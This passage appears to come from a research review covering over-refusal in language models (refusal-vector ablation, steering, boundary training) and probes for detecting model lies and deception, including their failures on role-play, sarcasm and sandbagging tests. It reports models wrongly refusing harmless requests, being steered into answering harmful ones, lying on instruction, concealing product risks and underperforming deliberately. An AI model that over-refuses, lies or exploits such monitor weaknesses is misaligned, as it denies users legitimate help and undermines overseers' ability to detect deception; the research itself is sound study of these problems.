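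Results on other datasets suggest that the vector is at least partly specific to the one it came from. On new prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset, ablating the vector removed about 60% of Llama 2 7B's wrongful refusals. It removed a third on a difficult selection from XSTest, where compliance rose from 13.6% to 42.4%, and about 15% on OKTest, another set of harmless questions, where compliance rose from 59% to 65%. A vector that tracked over-refusal in general should have had a more even effect.

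The cost also looks larger under a different grading method. The 3.1% figure comes from searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot". When Wang and colleagues had a trained classifier grade the replies to harmful requests, compliance rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, which is still far below the 46.1% for the raw vector.

The method worked in the other models too, but the gains were smaller. Llama 2 70B went from answering 4.7% of the hard harmless prompts to 30.5%, and its compliance with harmful requests fell slightly. In Llama 3 8B, compliance with harmless prompts rose from 27.3% to 47.6% and compliance with harmful ones from 3.1% to 6.1%. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning changed by about a point at most.

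### Partial orthogonalisation for ambiguous requests

Full orthogonalisation preserves everything that look-alikes share with harmful requests, so a shared feature can still lead to a refusal. Cutting the head off a fish, for example, has something in common with violence. Partial orthogonalisation subtracts only some of the overlap, so it preserves less of the shared features.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a cook who wants to cut the heads off fish. After full orthogonalisation, Llama 2 7B refused, calling the practice unsafe and unhygienic. When they subtracted less of the overlap, the model agreed to help but warned that removing the head could harm the fish's health. When they subtracted even less, it gave plain instructions.

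The same adjustment made the models answer more harmful requests, though how quickly this happened depended on the model. In Llama 2 13B, compliance with harmful requests stayed low while compliance with look-alikes rose substantially. In the three other models the researchers plotted, the two were harder to separate. The researchers suggest that heavy safety training had pushed Llama 2 13B's boundary so far towards caution that loosening it let the look-alikes through first. If they are right, a clean separation could mean that a model is overcautious rather than that it represents harm better.

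The fish example doesn't look like the correction of a yes-or-no misjudgement, because the replies passed through an intermediate stage of reluctant help. But it is only one example, and the method changes how strongly the model refuses, so it can't show whether the model's estimate of harm was wrong.

### The same text in different tasks

A request can also be harmless because of what the user wants done with a text. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B texts inside five tasks: judging sentiment, translating, answering questions from a passage, deciphering and rephrasing. One prompt asked for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" Labelling that sentence "negative" does not help anyone commit murder, so refusing is an over-refusal. They did not count rephrasing as harmless, because a more persuasive version of a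 harmful text can itself do harm.

They recorded activations at the last token and measured how well the prompts clustered using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are compact and far apart. Grouping the prompts by task gave a score of 0.45 at layer 12 of 32. Grouping them within a task by whether the model answered or refused gave at most 0.17. The over-refused prompts lay among the answered prompts for the same task, not with the harmful requests the model had refused.

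The wording of the task prompts accounts for much of this pattern. Every translation request uses the same opening words, and a probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by the sixth. Refused translation requests would therefore lie near answered ones whatever caused the refusal. The shared wording may also be why the result looks different from that of Zhao and colleagues, who used plain requests without shared task wording and found that refused harmless prompts lie closer to other refusals at the end of the prompt.

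The small shift inside each cluster is more informative. Maskey and colleagues computed an over-refusal direction by subtracting the activations for answered harmless prompts from those for refused ones. Just past the middle of the network, its cosine similarity with the harmful-refusal direction was 0.41. The over-refusal directions also differed between tasks, and it took more principal components to account for 80% of the variation in activations for over-refusals than for harmful refusals. The researchers conclude that harmful refusals, unlike over-refusals, share one direction across tasks.

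That conclusion rests on 48 over-refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis. Nearly half of the answered prompts they were compared with came from deciphering and question-answering, which produced no over-refusals. The published formula averages over all the prompts in each group, so the direction could partly separate translation and sentiment analysis from the other tasks. This would lower the cosine even if the over-refusals were very similar to harmful refusals.

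The researchers also ran a larger version with 12 tasks and 233 over-refusals, in which the cosine rose to 0.67 in Llama. It was 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B, which leaves little room for a separate over-refusal direction there. In Llama, a single direction captured 79.7% of the set of task directions for harmful refusals and 46.9% for over-refusals. That gap of 33 points shrank to four points in Qwen2.5-7B and six in Gemma. Maskey and colleagues therefore regard the over-refusal finding as established for Llama and only weakly supported in the other two models.

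The larger version gives better evidence that the task matters. Llama wrongly refused 36.7% of prompts to translate a passage and 24.0% of prompts to list its keywords, but only 1.6% of prompts to label its parts of speech and 0.5% of prompts to shuffle its words. All of these tasks leave the content of the text more or less unchanged. The number of prompts varied between tasks, so the texts may have varied too, but only a large difference in texts would produce a gap this wide.

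### A probe that may recognise the dataset

Maskey and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish over-refusals from correct refusals. It was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer. In the abstract, they interpret this as a sign that the two kinds of refusal separate early in the network.

Maskey and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper, where they warn that the harmful instructions and the sensitive task prompts came from different datasets and used different words, so the early separation may reflect the inputs rather than anything the model had learned about refusal. This seems right, because the model has done very little computation at the first layer, and a decision to refuse is unlikely to exist yet. A probe that can tell translation requests from hacking instructions would get the same score without detecting either kind of refusal. A better test would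 use harmful and harmless texts from one source in the same task, and change only the user's request to vary whether refusal is correct.

The search for a component responsible for over-refusal was less successful. Each test copied one attention head's output from a run where the model answered a prompt into a run where it refused. No head reversed more than 3 of the 49 over-refusals, so over-refusal in this model doesn't seem to depend on any single head.

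### What the interventions changed

Maskey and colleagues compared two ways of reducing over-refusal: ablating the general direction for harmful refusals, and task-conditioned steering, which used a correction specific to the task. The table shows their results alongside those of Wang and colleagues, with compliance rates converted into refusal rates.

| Model | Intervention | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
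|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Raw false-refusal vector | 85.2% → 0% | 97.7% → 53.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Orthogonalised false-refusal vector | 85.2% → 34.4% | 97.7% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General refusal direction | 55% → 25% | 65% → 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Task-conditioned steering | 55% → 0% | 65% → 30% |

Task-conditioned steering eliminated the over-refusals in the sample, but it also removed more than half of the correct refusals, though fewer than ablating the general direction did. If it had acted only on whatever causes over-refusal, it should have left the responses to harmful prompts almost unchanged. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' orthogonalised vector preserved nearly all of the correct refusals but left about 40% of the wrongful ones in place.

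The two studies used different models and prompts, so the table can't show which method is better. Maskey and colleagues report single runs, with no measure of how much the results vary. They advise using task-conditioned steering only when the developer is already highly confident that the task is harmless. That restriction makes the loss of correct refusals matter less, but the method then relies on someone else to recognise that the task is harmless.

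### Many directions and a single knob

These results seem to conflict with Joad and colleagues' finding that steering along any of 11 refusal directions, including one for over-refusal, produces the same behaviour. That finding may seem odd if over-refusals have their own directions, and those directions change from task to task.

Joad and colleagues added directions to the model's activations, which can cause refusals regardless of what caused the model's original mistaken refusals. Maskey and colleagues compared activations during those mistaken refusals and then tried to undo them. Undoing a refusal is harder than causing one, because the correction has to act on whatever caused that particular refusal.

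The measured overlap also fits both accounts. A cosine of 0.41 is within the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues typically found between kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Ablating the general direction cut Llama's over-refusals from 55% to 25%, so many of them depended on something they shared with correct refusals. The remaining 25% may have had another cause, or the ablation may have been too weak.

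The single-knob account predicts that adding an over-refusal direction from translation would make the model refuse more on every task. If the model refused more translations but its other refusals did not change, that would conflict with the account. Testing this would require directions from several tasks, moderate steering strengths, and enough over-refusals in each task to estimate a direction reliably.

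### Training on both sides of the boundary

Another approach is to teach the model where the boundary lies. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda while still answering other questions about politics. A civics tutor, for instance, has to explain an election without writing targeted propaganda.

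Training only on refusals moved the boundary much too far. In one run, refusal of harmful political prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and unsafe replies on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. However, wrongful refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, a problem that tests on harmful prompts alone would have missed. XSTest includes safe questions about killing Python processes and buying cans of coke. Nothing in the training data concerned these topics, so the model had become more likely to refuse in general.

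To sharpen the boundary, the researchers rewrote harmful training prompts in two ways, as a harmful paraphrase and as a harmless request on the same topic. They then added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data. For these requests, the training penalised any change from the original model's predicted words, which discouraged the model from learning to refuse them.

On 1,539 new pairs, the added examples reduced wrongful refusals from 32.94% to 4.16%, but also reduced correct refusals of the harmful members from 91.88% to 87.72%. This was a far better trade-off than either intervention on Llama-3.1-8B achieved.

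The choice of harmless answers also mattered. López-Ávila and colleagues compared training on answers from an outside dataset with training on answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself and a classifier had checked. The second kind reduced wrongful refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in unsafe replies. The two sets differed in both the source of the answers and whether they had been checked, so the comparison can't separate those effects.

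The evidence about the boundary has two limits. The same generator wrote the training and test pairs, though from different source prompts. If the generator tends to phrase harmless requests in a recognisable way, the model could learn that phrasing instead of the difference between informing and manipulating. The researchers also have not finished checking the two sets for near-duplicates. Pairs written by people would be a stronger test.

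López-Ávila and colleagues measured only behaviour. The trained model may have acquired a better estimate of harm, a weaker link from political topics to refusal, or a set of cues for this one kind of request. Comparing activations on the same pairs before and after training could distinguish these explanations. A better estimate of harm should move the harmless members of the pairs away from the harmful ones along a harm direction, whereas a weaker link from political topics to refusal should barely change their position along it.

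### When people dispute the correct label

All these measurements assume that someone knows which requests a model should answer. XSTest avoids borderline cases by using only clearly safe questions, but OR-Bench deliberately includes requests closer to the boundary. Cui and colleagues count a refusal as a mistake whenever a safe and helpful answer is possible. One of their examples is a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for. An answer would help an honest shopkeeper but also a thief who told the same story.

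OR-Bench's labels reflect the standards of the three models that voted on its prompts. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge and dropped it because it was too conservative and agreed less with the others. Dropping it may have made the labels more consistent, but it also moved the boundary towards the more permissive models. Agreement with human experts doesn't fully resolve this, because the experts were the paper's authors and other researchers who knew its guidelines. Even they disagreed with some of the reference labels, calling 8% of the harmful prompts safe and 5.3% of the safe ones harmful.

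Maskey and colleagues define over-refusal as refusing a harmless task, however harmful the text it contains. Yet they class 66 refusals of sentiment analysis and translation tasks as correct. Applying their definition strictly would move those 66 into the over-refusal group, which has only 48, so the over-refusal direction would come from a very different set of examples.

Companies also change where they draw the line. Anthropic kept Fable 5's restrictions for Fable 5.1 but made an exception that lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. Refusing such a search followed the rules for Fable 5 but would be an error for Fable 5.1, even though the request and its possible consequences are the same. Anthropic makes similar choices when it grades responses to harmful requests. In one test, the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's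 deliberately strict grading flagged such replies for their procedural detail, but a grader who gave more weight to harm reduction could have passed them.

López-Ávila and colleagues describe the boundary between manipulation and legitimate political information as a normative choice, not an objective fact. If so, a probe for "harmful political requests" can only be accurate relative to a stated policy. The first of the three explanations also becomes harder to apply, because a model that refuses the shopkeeper may have misjudged the harm, or it may have estimated the same small risk as everyone else and applied a stricter standard.

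Researchers can reduce the problem by building a direction from requests whose labels nobody disputes, then scoring the disputed requests separately. If the disputed requests score between the two undisputed groups, the direction may be tracking something like degree of risk, and choosing a policy amounts to choosing a threshold. If their scores split by topic or task wording, moving the threshold would not turn one policy into another.

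## Telling deception from mistakes, role-play and white lies

People disagree about which statements are lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition that goes back to Don Fallis, in which a speaker lies by stating something they believe to be false. This excludes honest mistakes, because the speaker believes what they said. Deception is broader, since it includes any attempt to give someone a false belief, even one that uses only true statements.

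### Seven replies about one cake

Suppose a friend has baked a cake that is burnt and tastes bad, and asks a guest what they think of it.

| Kind of reply | What the guest says | True? | Does the guest believe it? | Meant to mislead? | Kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious lie | "It made everyone ill." | No | No | Yes | No |
| White lie | "It's delicious." | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | "It isn't burnt," from a guest who has tried only the icing | No | Yes | No | Either |
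| Role-played falsehood | "It's delicious," as a line in a play the two are rehearsing | No | No | No | Either |
| Lie by omission | "The icing is lovely," so that the friend will think the cake is good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Truthful tact | "It's a bit burnt, but the icing is lovely." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blunt truth | "It's burnt and it tastes bad." | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The white lie and the malicious lie differ only in kindness, and so do truthful tact and blunt truth. The white lie and the role-played line use the same words, and the guest doesn't believe them in either case, but the friend knows the rehearsal is a performance. In both tact and the lie by omission, the guest says only true things, so only the guest's intention separates them. By Fallis's definition, the omission is deceptive but isn't a lie.

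To apply these distinctions to a language model, researchers need a stand-in for belief. Von Klinski and colleagues use the model's "default belief", which is the answer it gives consistently in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant when it has no reason to lie. They check for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. Intention is harder to measure, so most experiments supply it by telling the model to lie. The instruction then becomes a confounder, because it appears in the examples of lying but not in the honest ones.

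### Truths, hallucinations and lies

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, compared lies with hallucinations, the closest thing a model has to honest mistakes. A hallucination is a false answer that a model gives when it is trying to answer correctly. The researchers recorded activations in Llama-3.1-8B for correct answers, wrong answers to ordinary questions, and false answers to prompts that told the model to lie. They plotted these activations along two principal components.

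Truths and hallucinations overlapped in the first few layers. Lies became distinct from both between about layers 4 and 10. Truths and hallucinations separated more slowly and still overlapped somewhat in the deeper layers, where hallucinations were generally closer to truths than lies were.

A model that represented the intention to lie would produce this pattern, but so would one whose activations only recorded the instruction to lie. The truths and hallucinations both came from prompts without that instruction, which could be enough to explain why they group together. The instruction can't explain why truths differ from hallucinations, but the questions might. A model tends to get obscure questions wrong, so the activations could differ because the subject is unfamiliar.

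Huan and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that produce a lie. They used prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and converted the activation at each layer into the word the model would predict if it stopped there. At the question mark, late layers predicted "Canberra". At the template tokens between the question and the reply, where Zhao and colleagues had looked for refusal, intermediate layers predicted wrong cities such as Sydney. Intermediate layers also predicted answers at these tokens when the model told the truth, so this early prediction is not specific to lying.

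The researchers ablated the feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, by setting their outputs to zero. Doing this at the template tokens in roughly the first 15 layers made the model worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. The same ablation had little effect on truthful answers. The researchers also blocked attention between particular tokens to trace the rough order in which information moves. The subject of the question reaches the template tokens around layer 10, the instruction to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12, and the result reaches the last token around layer 13. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar structure in somewhat later layers.

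### Removing twelve attention heads

Huan and colleagues searched the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B for those that mattered most for lying. They selected heads one at a time, each time adding the head whose removal, together with those already selected, reduced lying most. They used questions that the model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time when asked normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Removing 12 heads reduced the rate of wrong answers to the model's ordinary hallucination rate, even when the model was told to lie.

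The effect also appeared in longer replies. When the researchers asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed it described the founder of Amazon.

This is good evidence that instructed lying depends on a small number of heads. But lying here means giving a wrong answer when told to, and removing heads that only carry the instruction from the prompt to the reply would produce the same result, because the model would answer as if nobody had asked it to lie. To separate lying from following instructions, a researcher could remove the 12 heads and test whether the model still follows other odd instructions, such as answering in rhyme, and whether it still lies when nobody has told it to.

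Huan and colleagues ran a test of the second kind with a steering vector instead of the heads. They built the vector from 200 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair told the model to lie and the other told it to be truthful. Steering towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% when the prompt asked for lies, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 61.3% to 59.7%.

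They then used the vector on a simulated salesperson who knew a product's faults. In one conversation, a customer with sensitive skin asked about a bicycle helmet that caused severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users. The unsteered salesperson began by saying that only a tiny fraction of customers had any problems, while the steered one disclosed the risk in its first reply. Across 20 seller personalities, agents steered towards honesty generally got better sales ratings than unsteered agents that were equally honest. The vector therefore does more than change how the model responds to explicit requests to lie, although some of the personalities did tell it to sell at all costs.

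### White lies, malicious lies and tact

Huan and colleagues built two more vectors. One runs from white lies to malicious lies, and the other runs from lies by omission to lies by commission, which are statements the speaker knows to be false. They tested each vector on 100 prompts that asked for one type of lie. The table, from the paper's appendix, gives the share of replies classified as the requested type.

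| | White lie | Malicious lie | Lie by commission | Lie by omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 34% | 56% | 75% | 96% |
| Steering towards the requested type | 44% | 71% | 95% | 98% |
| Steering away from it | 9% | 5% | 6% | 13% |

Steering away had much larger effects than steering towards. A vector could suppress a type of lie by pushing the model to the opposite type, by making it truthful or by damaging the reply. These rates don't show which happened, and the table has no random vector for comparison.

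Huan and colleagues conclude that the types of lie are distinctly separable inside the model. For white and malicious lies, though, what separates them may just be kindness. Suppose an activation had two coordinates, one for lying and one for kindness. The four relevant replies about the cake would be:

| Reply | Lying | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| White lie | 1 | 1 |
| Malicious lie | 1 | 0 |
| Truthful tact | 0 | 1 |
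| Blunt truth | 0 | 0 |

White lies minus malicious lies gives (0, 1), which is kindness alone. A tactful truth would score as high along this direction as a white lie, so the direction can't distinguish them. White lies minus truthful tact gives (1, 0), which could tell the two apart.

The paper's example is a burnt cake. The prompt told the model to be a malicious liar, and the unsteered model told the user to stick to takeaways. Steering towards white lies made it call the cake "divine". With the honesty vector added as well, the model said that the cake had turned out beautifully, if "a bit golden brown", and was sure to taste amazing. This is closer to the truth about the colour but still false about the taste, so combining the vectors did not produce the tact that might have been expected.

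Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a different contrast in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, where they trained probes for 16 types of deception in Gemma 2 9B. For white lies, they compared an instruction to tell a pleasant lie to spare people's feelings with an instruction to answer plainly even when the truth is mildly negative. The resulting direction is a white lie minus a blunt truth, or (1, 1), so a tactful truth and a malicious lie would get the same score.

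The white-lie probe may have captured little to do with kindness. Its scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.97 with those of a group of probes that included evasion, exaggeration and forgery. Forgery isn't kind, so what the probes share is more likely to be deception in general or some feature of instructions to deceive. The probes were also trained on plain facts, such as the size of the blue whale, where a lie wouldn't spare anyone's feelings.

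No published experiment seems to compare a model's activations for white lies with those for tactful truths. *TactfulToM* (2025) has 100 conversations and about 6,700 questions on five categories of white lie, but it tests whether models understand other people's white lies and scores only the models' answers. A direct test would need a white lie, a tactful truth, a malicious lie and a blunt truth for each situation, matched for length and warmth. A direction for lying should separate the white lies from the tactful truths as well as it separates the malicious lies from the blunt truths.

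### When honest text sets off a deception probe

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one of the best-known deception probes in 2025. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the training examples came in pairs with the same factual statement as the model's reply. One example followed an instruction to act as an honest person, and the other an instruction to act as a deceptive one. A logistic regression learned to distinguish the two using the activations over the reply. The researchers left out the last five tokens, so the probe might get "The blue whale is the" but not the end of the sentence, and couldn't learn from whether the statement was true.

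The probe transferred well to more realistic deception, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming. Huan and colleagues report that it detected 95 to 99% of deceptive replies, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But it sometimes fired on honest replies, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes may detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself.

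Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this weakness by applying two of the original probes for Llama 3.3 70B to replies that contained falsehoods or deceptive lines but were not meant to mislead anyone. One probe had been trained on the paired instructions and the other on role-playing scenarios. Both had false-alarm rates between 87% and 100% on sarcasm, on a game called "wrong answers only", and on replies in which an actor rehearsed a student's false excuse.

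Both probes did much better when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive reply, with false-alarm rates below 36%. If deceptive text alone were enough to set them off, they should have fired here too. They may respond more when the model voices the deceptive line in the first person. Averaging could also explain the difference, because the probe's score is the mean over the whole reply, which in the published examples includes the model's note about its translation or paraphrase.

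In another test, the model spoke as an alien who had just arrived on Earth. This produced few false alarms, but some of the replies may have been true, since in the published example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. When the model played a medieval peasant, the role-playing probe had a false-alarm rate of 96% and the other probe 4%, so two probes for "deception" can disagree about almost all of the same replies.

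Natarajan and colleagues found the opposite error when a model played a Boeing spokesperson. It had been told to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When a customer asked about software problems in the 737 MAX, the model answered truthfully, but a probe trained with the original instructions flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that such a probe may flag the truth when the role calls for a lie. If so, it would partly be measuring whether the model stays in its role.

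### Holding the persona constant

Von Klinski and colleagues tested that possibility on a much larger scale. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each play 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five were real-world types such as a flat-earther, five came from fiction, and five were historical, such as a medieval physician. Each persona got about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs were wrong. Every model answered each question twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant. The dataset has 8,916 replies to 1,486 questions, and one of the researchers reviewed them by hand.

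For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant said it was real and the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it. In the original data, all the false replies follow a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that sets a persona, and all the true ones follow the assistant system prompt. A probe could therefore score perfectly just by detecting which prompt was used.

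The researchers therefore placed both replies after the persona prompt, a set-up they call shared-persona prefill. The model now processes either the theorist's false answer or the assistant's true one in the same context. They also built three tests in which truth goes against a likely confounder:

| Confounder | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | A quiz game rewards wrong answers, so the model comes to expect them |
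| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but needn't say so |
| Compliance | The prompt requires square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]" as the answer to 7 + 6 |

The next table shows how well six of the ten probes ranked true replies above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, measured by AUROC.

| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
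|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Goldowsky-Dill's paired instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill's role-playing scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
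| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probe designed by Alan Cooney and colleagues fell the most, from 0.901 to 0.328. It adds the question "Did you lie?" after a reply and reads the activations at the model's answer. With the persona prompt held constant, it tended to rank the conspiracy theorist's falsehoods as more honest than the assistant's truths.

This wasn't only because the true replies came from another context. The same probe scored 0.991 when both replies followed the assistant prompt instead, where the true reply also suits the role. The probe therefore worked when truth and the role agreed but failed when they conflicted.

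### Training on answers that defy an instruction

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, including negated ones, and on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one prompt, they told the model always to answer "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data included both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled a lie. The honest answer to these questions breaks the instruction and is also very unlikely, with over 99% of the probability shared between the two candidate answers going to the false one across the three models. The probe therefore couldn't rely on compliance or likelihood to tell honest answers from lies.

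In a step-by-step comparison in Llama, a basic truth probe that read the last token of a bare statement scored 0.607 with the same persona prompt. Reading the token that ends the model's turn raised the score to 0.898. Putting the statements in a chat format made little difference (0.885), and adding the instructions to answer wrongly raised the score to about 0.975. Most of the improvement on personas therefore came from the choice of token. The added examples did most to raise the compliance test score, which went from 0.105 to 1.000.

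In Gemma 4, the added examples mattered far more. The chat version without them scored 0.215 with the same persona prompt, compared with 0.988 for the new probe. In Gemma 3, the new probe scored 0.900, slightly below the 0.934 for the probe trained on replies to the same prompts. The new probe usually did worst on fictional personas, scoring only 0.693 on a British wizard in Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that facts about a well-documented fictional world may be entangled with facts about the real one.

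The perfect scores on the confounder tests are weaker evidence than the persona results, because the training data was designed to separate truth from such confounders. It contained no personas. But the study can't show whether the probe can distinguish lies from honest mistakes. The researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so every false reply in the dataset contradicts what the model would normally say.

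### A failure the three confounders don't explain

Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that compliance and likelihood help explain why the probes fail with personas. The results across probes only partly support this explanation. Two of the earlier probes in Llama barely changed when the persona prompt was held constant, scoring 0.885 and 0.901. Yet their compliance scores were 0.105 and 0.032, lower than the 0.141 of the "Did you lie?" probe, whose performance collapsed. Using the wrong brackets may be too different from stepping out of character for one to predict the other.

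Gemma 4 is a clearer exception. Its "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 on the personas with their original prompts, but only 0.171 with the same persona prompt. None of the three confounders can explain this drop, and the researchers conclude that there are probably other confounders still to be found.

The model may be answering "Did you lie?" in character. A conspiracy theorist who believes the Moon landing was faked would be lying if they said it was real. The Nora test might miss this because it describes one private belief about arithmetic and leaves the model free to disagree, whereas the persona prompts set up a whole outlook. A simple check would be to compare the model's answers to the follow-up question in the two tests.

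### Does a role-played falsehood count as a lie?

Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest, because the character is not trying to mislead anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues instead label a medieval physician's false beliefs as lies, because the model would deny them in its ordinary role. A probe that fires on both therefore produces a false positive in the first study and a true positive in the second.

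Von Klinski and colleagues define lies by the model's default belief, so false statements made in role-play can count. They grant that these replies are not clear examples of deception, but chose the definition for safety reasons. A user who reads that bleeding cures a fever gets the same bad advice whatever the model's reason for giving it, and models can drift into a persona during a long conversation without anyone asking for one. The definition also gives researchers a label they can check without deciding what a character intends.

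Some evidence also suggests that a model playing a role doesn't adopt the character's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models historical personas and used truth probes to score claims that those people would have accepted but that are now known to be false. The persona prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on how they represented truth. Even fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character replies moved such claims only 0.05 towards "true", on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. This suggests that the model states things it still represents as false, which fits Fallis's definition.

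Two details weaken that conclusion. The fine-tuned models' score for these claims was 0.43, so the claims must have scored well above zero before training. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly reflect how plausible or familiar a claim is. They also put the claims in the user's message, so they didn't measure the model's activations while it was making them.

Other kinds of training can change a model's representation of truth as well as what it says. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. In Llama, this training moved false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, 0.28 towards "true". The model stood by its false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned personas. As a model's representation of truth shifts, its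 falsehoods become less like lies and more like mistakes, although they may be just as harmful.

The definition's main drawback is that it ignores what the listener knows. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a flat-earther isn't deceived when it says that the Earth is flat, but a visitor to a company's chatbot might be if they don't know the company gave it that role. The model could produce the same words from the same persona prompt in both cases, so a label based only on the default belief can't separate them.

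It may make sense for a monitor to check separately whether the reply contradicts what the model would normally say and whether the user knows the model is playing a part. The new probe is a reasonable candidate for the first check. Natarajan and colleagues note that AI companies would want probes to separate worrying behaviour from harmless role-play, which also requires the second check.

### Whether one probe can catch every kind of lie

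Natarajan and colleagues tested how much a probe depends on the type of deception in its training instructions. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layer and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC in Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B, while the choice of facts explained less than 5% in either model. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But the instructions also differ in wording, length and how unusual they are, so the result shows only that the probes are sensitive to something in the instructions.

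Their standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. The best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each set raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on the same data. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie.

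They generated a test set for each type of lie to find out whether a specialised probe would work when the type is known in advance. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only eight. On some test sets, many of the probes did well, which again suggests that the probes share a general component. Probes for seven non-deceptive behaviours, including jokes, role-play and hallucination, formed a separate group, so the general component isn't simply a response to any unusual instruction.

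Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on different types of lies (fabrications, omissions or exaggerations). They tested the probes in Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, on four parts of Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors. In one part the model claims to be something it isn't, and in another it hides a user's gender. The other two concern dangerous knowledge. In one the model gives wrong answers in a harmful context, and in the other it denies having knowledge that it has.

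No single type of training lie worked best on every test. At an early layer, training on exaggerations worked best for the model's false claims about itself, fabrications for its wrong answers, and omissions for its denials of knowledge. For the hidden gender, the best probe was trained on none of the three types. The order changed at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Training on all three types together was never best at either layer, so adding variety doesn't necessarily produce a more general probe. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance, so they may be partly due to chance.

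On denials of dangerous knowledge, a logistic-regression probe scored 0.14 at the early layer and 0.13 at the later one, so it consistently ranked the lies as more honest than the truths. Probes trained on activations from the same test reached about 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to tell the two apart. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way from direct fabrications. A simpler explanation may be that safety training rewards a model for not sharing dangerous knowledge. A false "I don't know" is then the compliant reply, and a probe that partly tracks compliance would score it as honest.

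### Choosing components that transfer

If the information is present but the probe uses the wrong part of it, restricting the probe to better components might help. Yoo and Skapars, whose role-playing probe transferred poorly to other kinds of deception, tried this with the first 100 principal components of the training activations. They used labelled examples from each new dataset to find the components that transferred best, and 8 to 15 components were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the new data.

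A deployed monitor wouldn't have those labels, so they also chose components by what each seemed to represent. For each component, a language model read the training examples at both extremes, described the difference and rated how well that difference should generalise. Restricting a probe to the 19 top-rated components raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, which closed 78% of the gap to the best selection. On deliberate underperformance, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap.

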